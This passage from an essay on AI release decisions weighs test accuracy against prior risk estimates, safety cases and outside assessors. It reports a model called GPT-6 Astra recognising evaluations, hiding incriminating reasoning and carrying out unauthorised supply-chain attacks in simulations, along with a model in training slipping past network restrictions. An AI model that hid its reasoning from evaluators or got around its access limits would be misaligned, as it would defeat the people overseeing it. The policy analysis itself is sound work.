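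Comparing each model with the one before would also be a weak standard, because a new model could meet it by behaving as badly as the earlier one. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. A successor that carried out these attacks as often as GPT-6 Astra would still meet the standard.

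### What must the test be able to detect?

The company from the first section shows what such rules assume. It can release a model now or spend six months and 1 unit on halving the risk of a 1,000-unit catastrophe, so it should wait if the risk is above 0.2%. Suppose it runs a quick test and waits only if the test flags the model as dangerous, meaning that the model would cause the catastrophe if released now. This rule is right only if the risk is above 0.2% after a flag and below 0.2% after a pass. That depends on the accuracy of the test and on the risk before the test.

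| Dangerous models that the test flags | Safe models that it flags | The rule is right if the risk before the test is between |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.002% and 17% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.02% and 1.8% |
| 99% | 40% | 0.08% and 11% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.10% and 0.23% |

With the test in the second row, people who put the risk at 0.05% and people who put it at 1% can support the same rule. If-then commitments are therefore attractive when nobody trusts the estimates. But a person who starts at 5% should reject the rule, because a pass lowers the risk only to about 0.6%, and the company should still wait. A person who starts at 0.01% should also reject it, because even a flag raises the risk only to 0.09%.

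The third row could be the same test with a stricter pass mark. It catches nearly all the dangerous models but also flags many safe ones, so it suits people who think the risk is fairly high. Anyone who chooses a pass mark is therefore relying on a rough idea of the risk, even if they never state it. A better test, like the one in the first row, suits people with a much wider range of risk estimates. Improving the test may do more than another survey of p(doom) to produce a rule that both sceptics and worried people can accept.

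In the last row, most of the dangerous models behave well while people are watching, and the rule is right only for a tiny range of estimates. This may be a real problem. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably good at recognising when researchers are evaluating it, and that it can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Passing an alignment test is weak evidence of how a model like this will behave elsewhere. A failure is more informative, because a model would gain little by appearing worse at following instructions than it is. So OpenAI's evidence for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was probably stronger than any evidence from similar tests that a model is safe to release.

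A test also has to happen before the danger arises. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. That model was still in training, so no rule about releases would have applied. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

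OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate checks for research, internal use and public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that document, says the company halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after a loss-of-control incident and later built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. During training, OpenAI also requires a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. The company accepts that this will slow its releases.

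A safety case requires the company to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so poor evidence should lead to fewer releases. Under the simple rule, the company releases a model unless a test flags it, so a bad test leads to more. The safety case suits somebody who initially puts the risk at 5% and wouldn't accept a single passed test, but it will seem wasteful to somebody who starts at 0.01%. The two would still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

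The company that judges the evidence about a model's safety also wants to sell the model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and what the assessors may publish. Outside assessors can make it harder for a company to weaken its safety standards quietly, though a model that can detect OpenAI's tests may also detect theirs. They also can't make a company keep a promise that it has qualified. Anthropic's commitment to pause, for example, now applies only when the company is well ahead of its rivals, so even a perfect test of its model can't settle whether it will stop.
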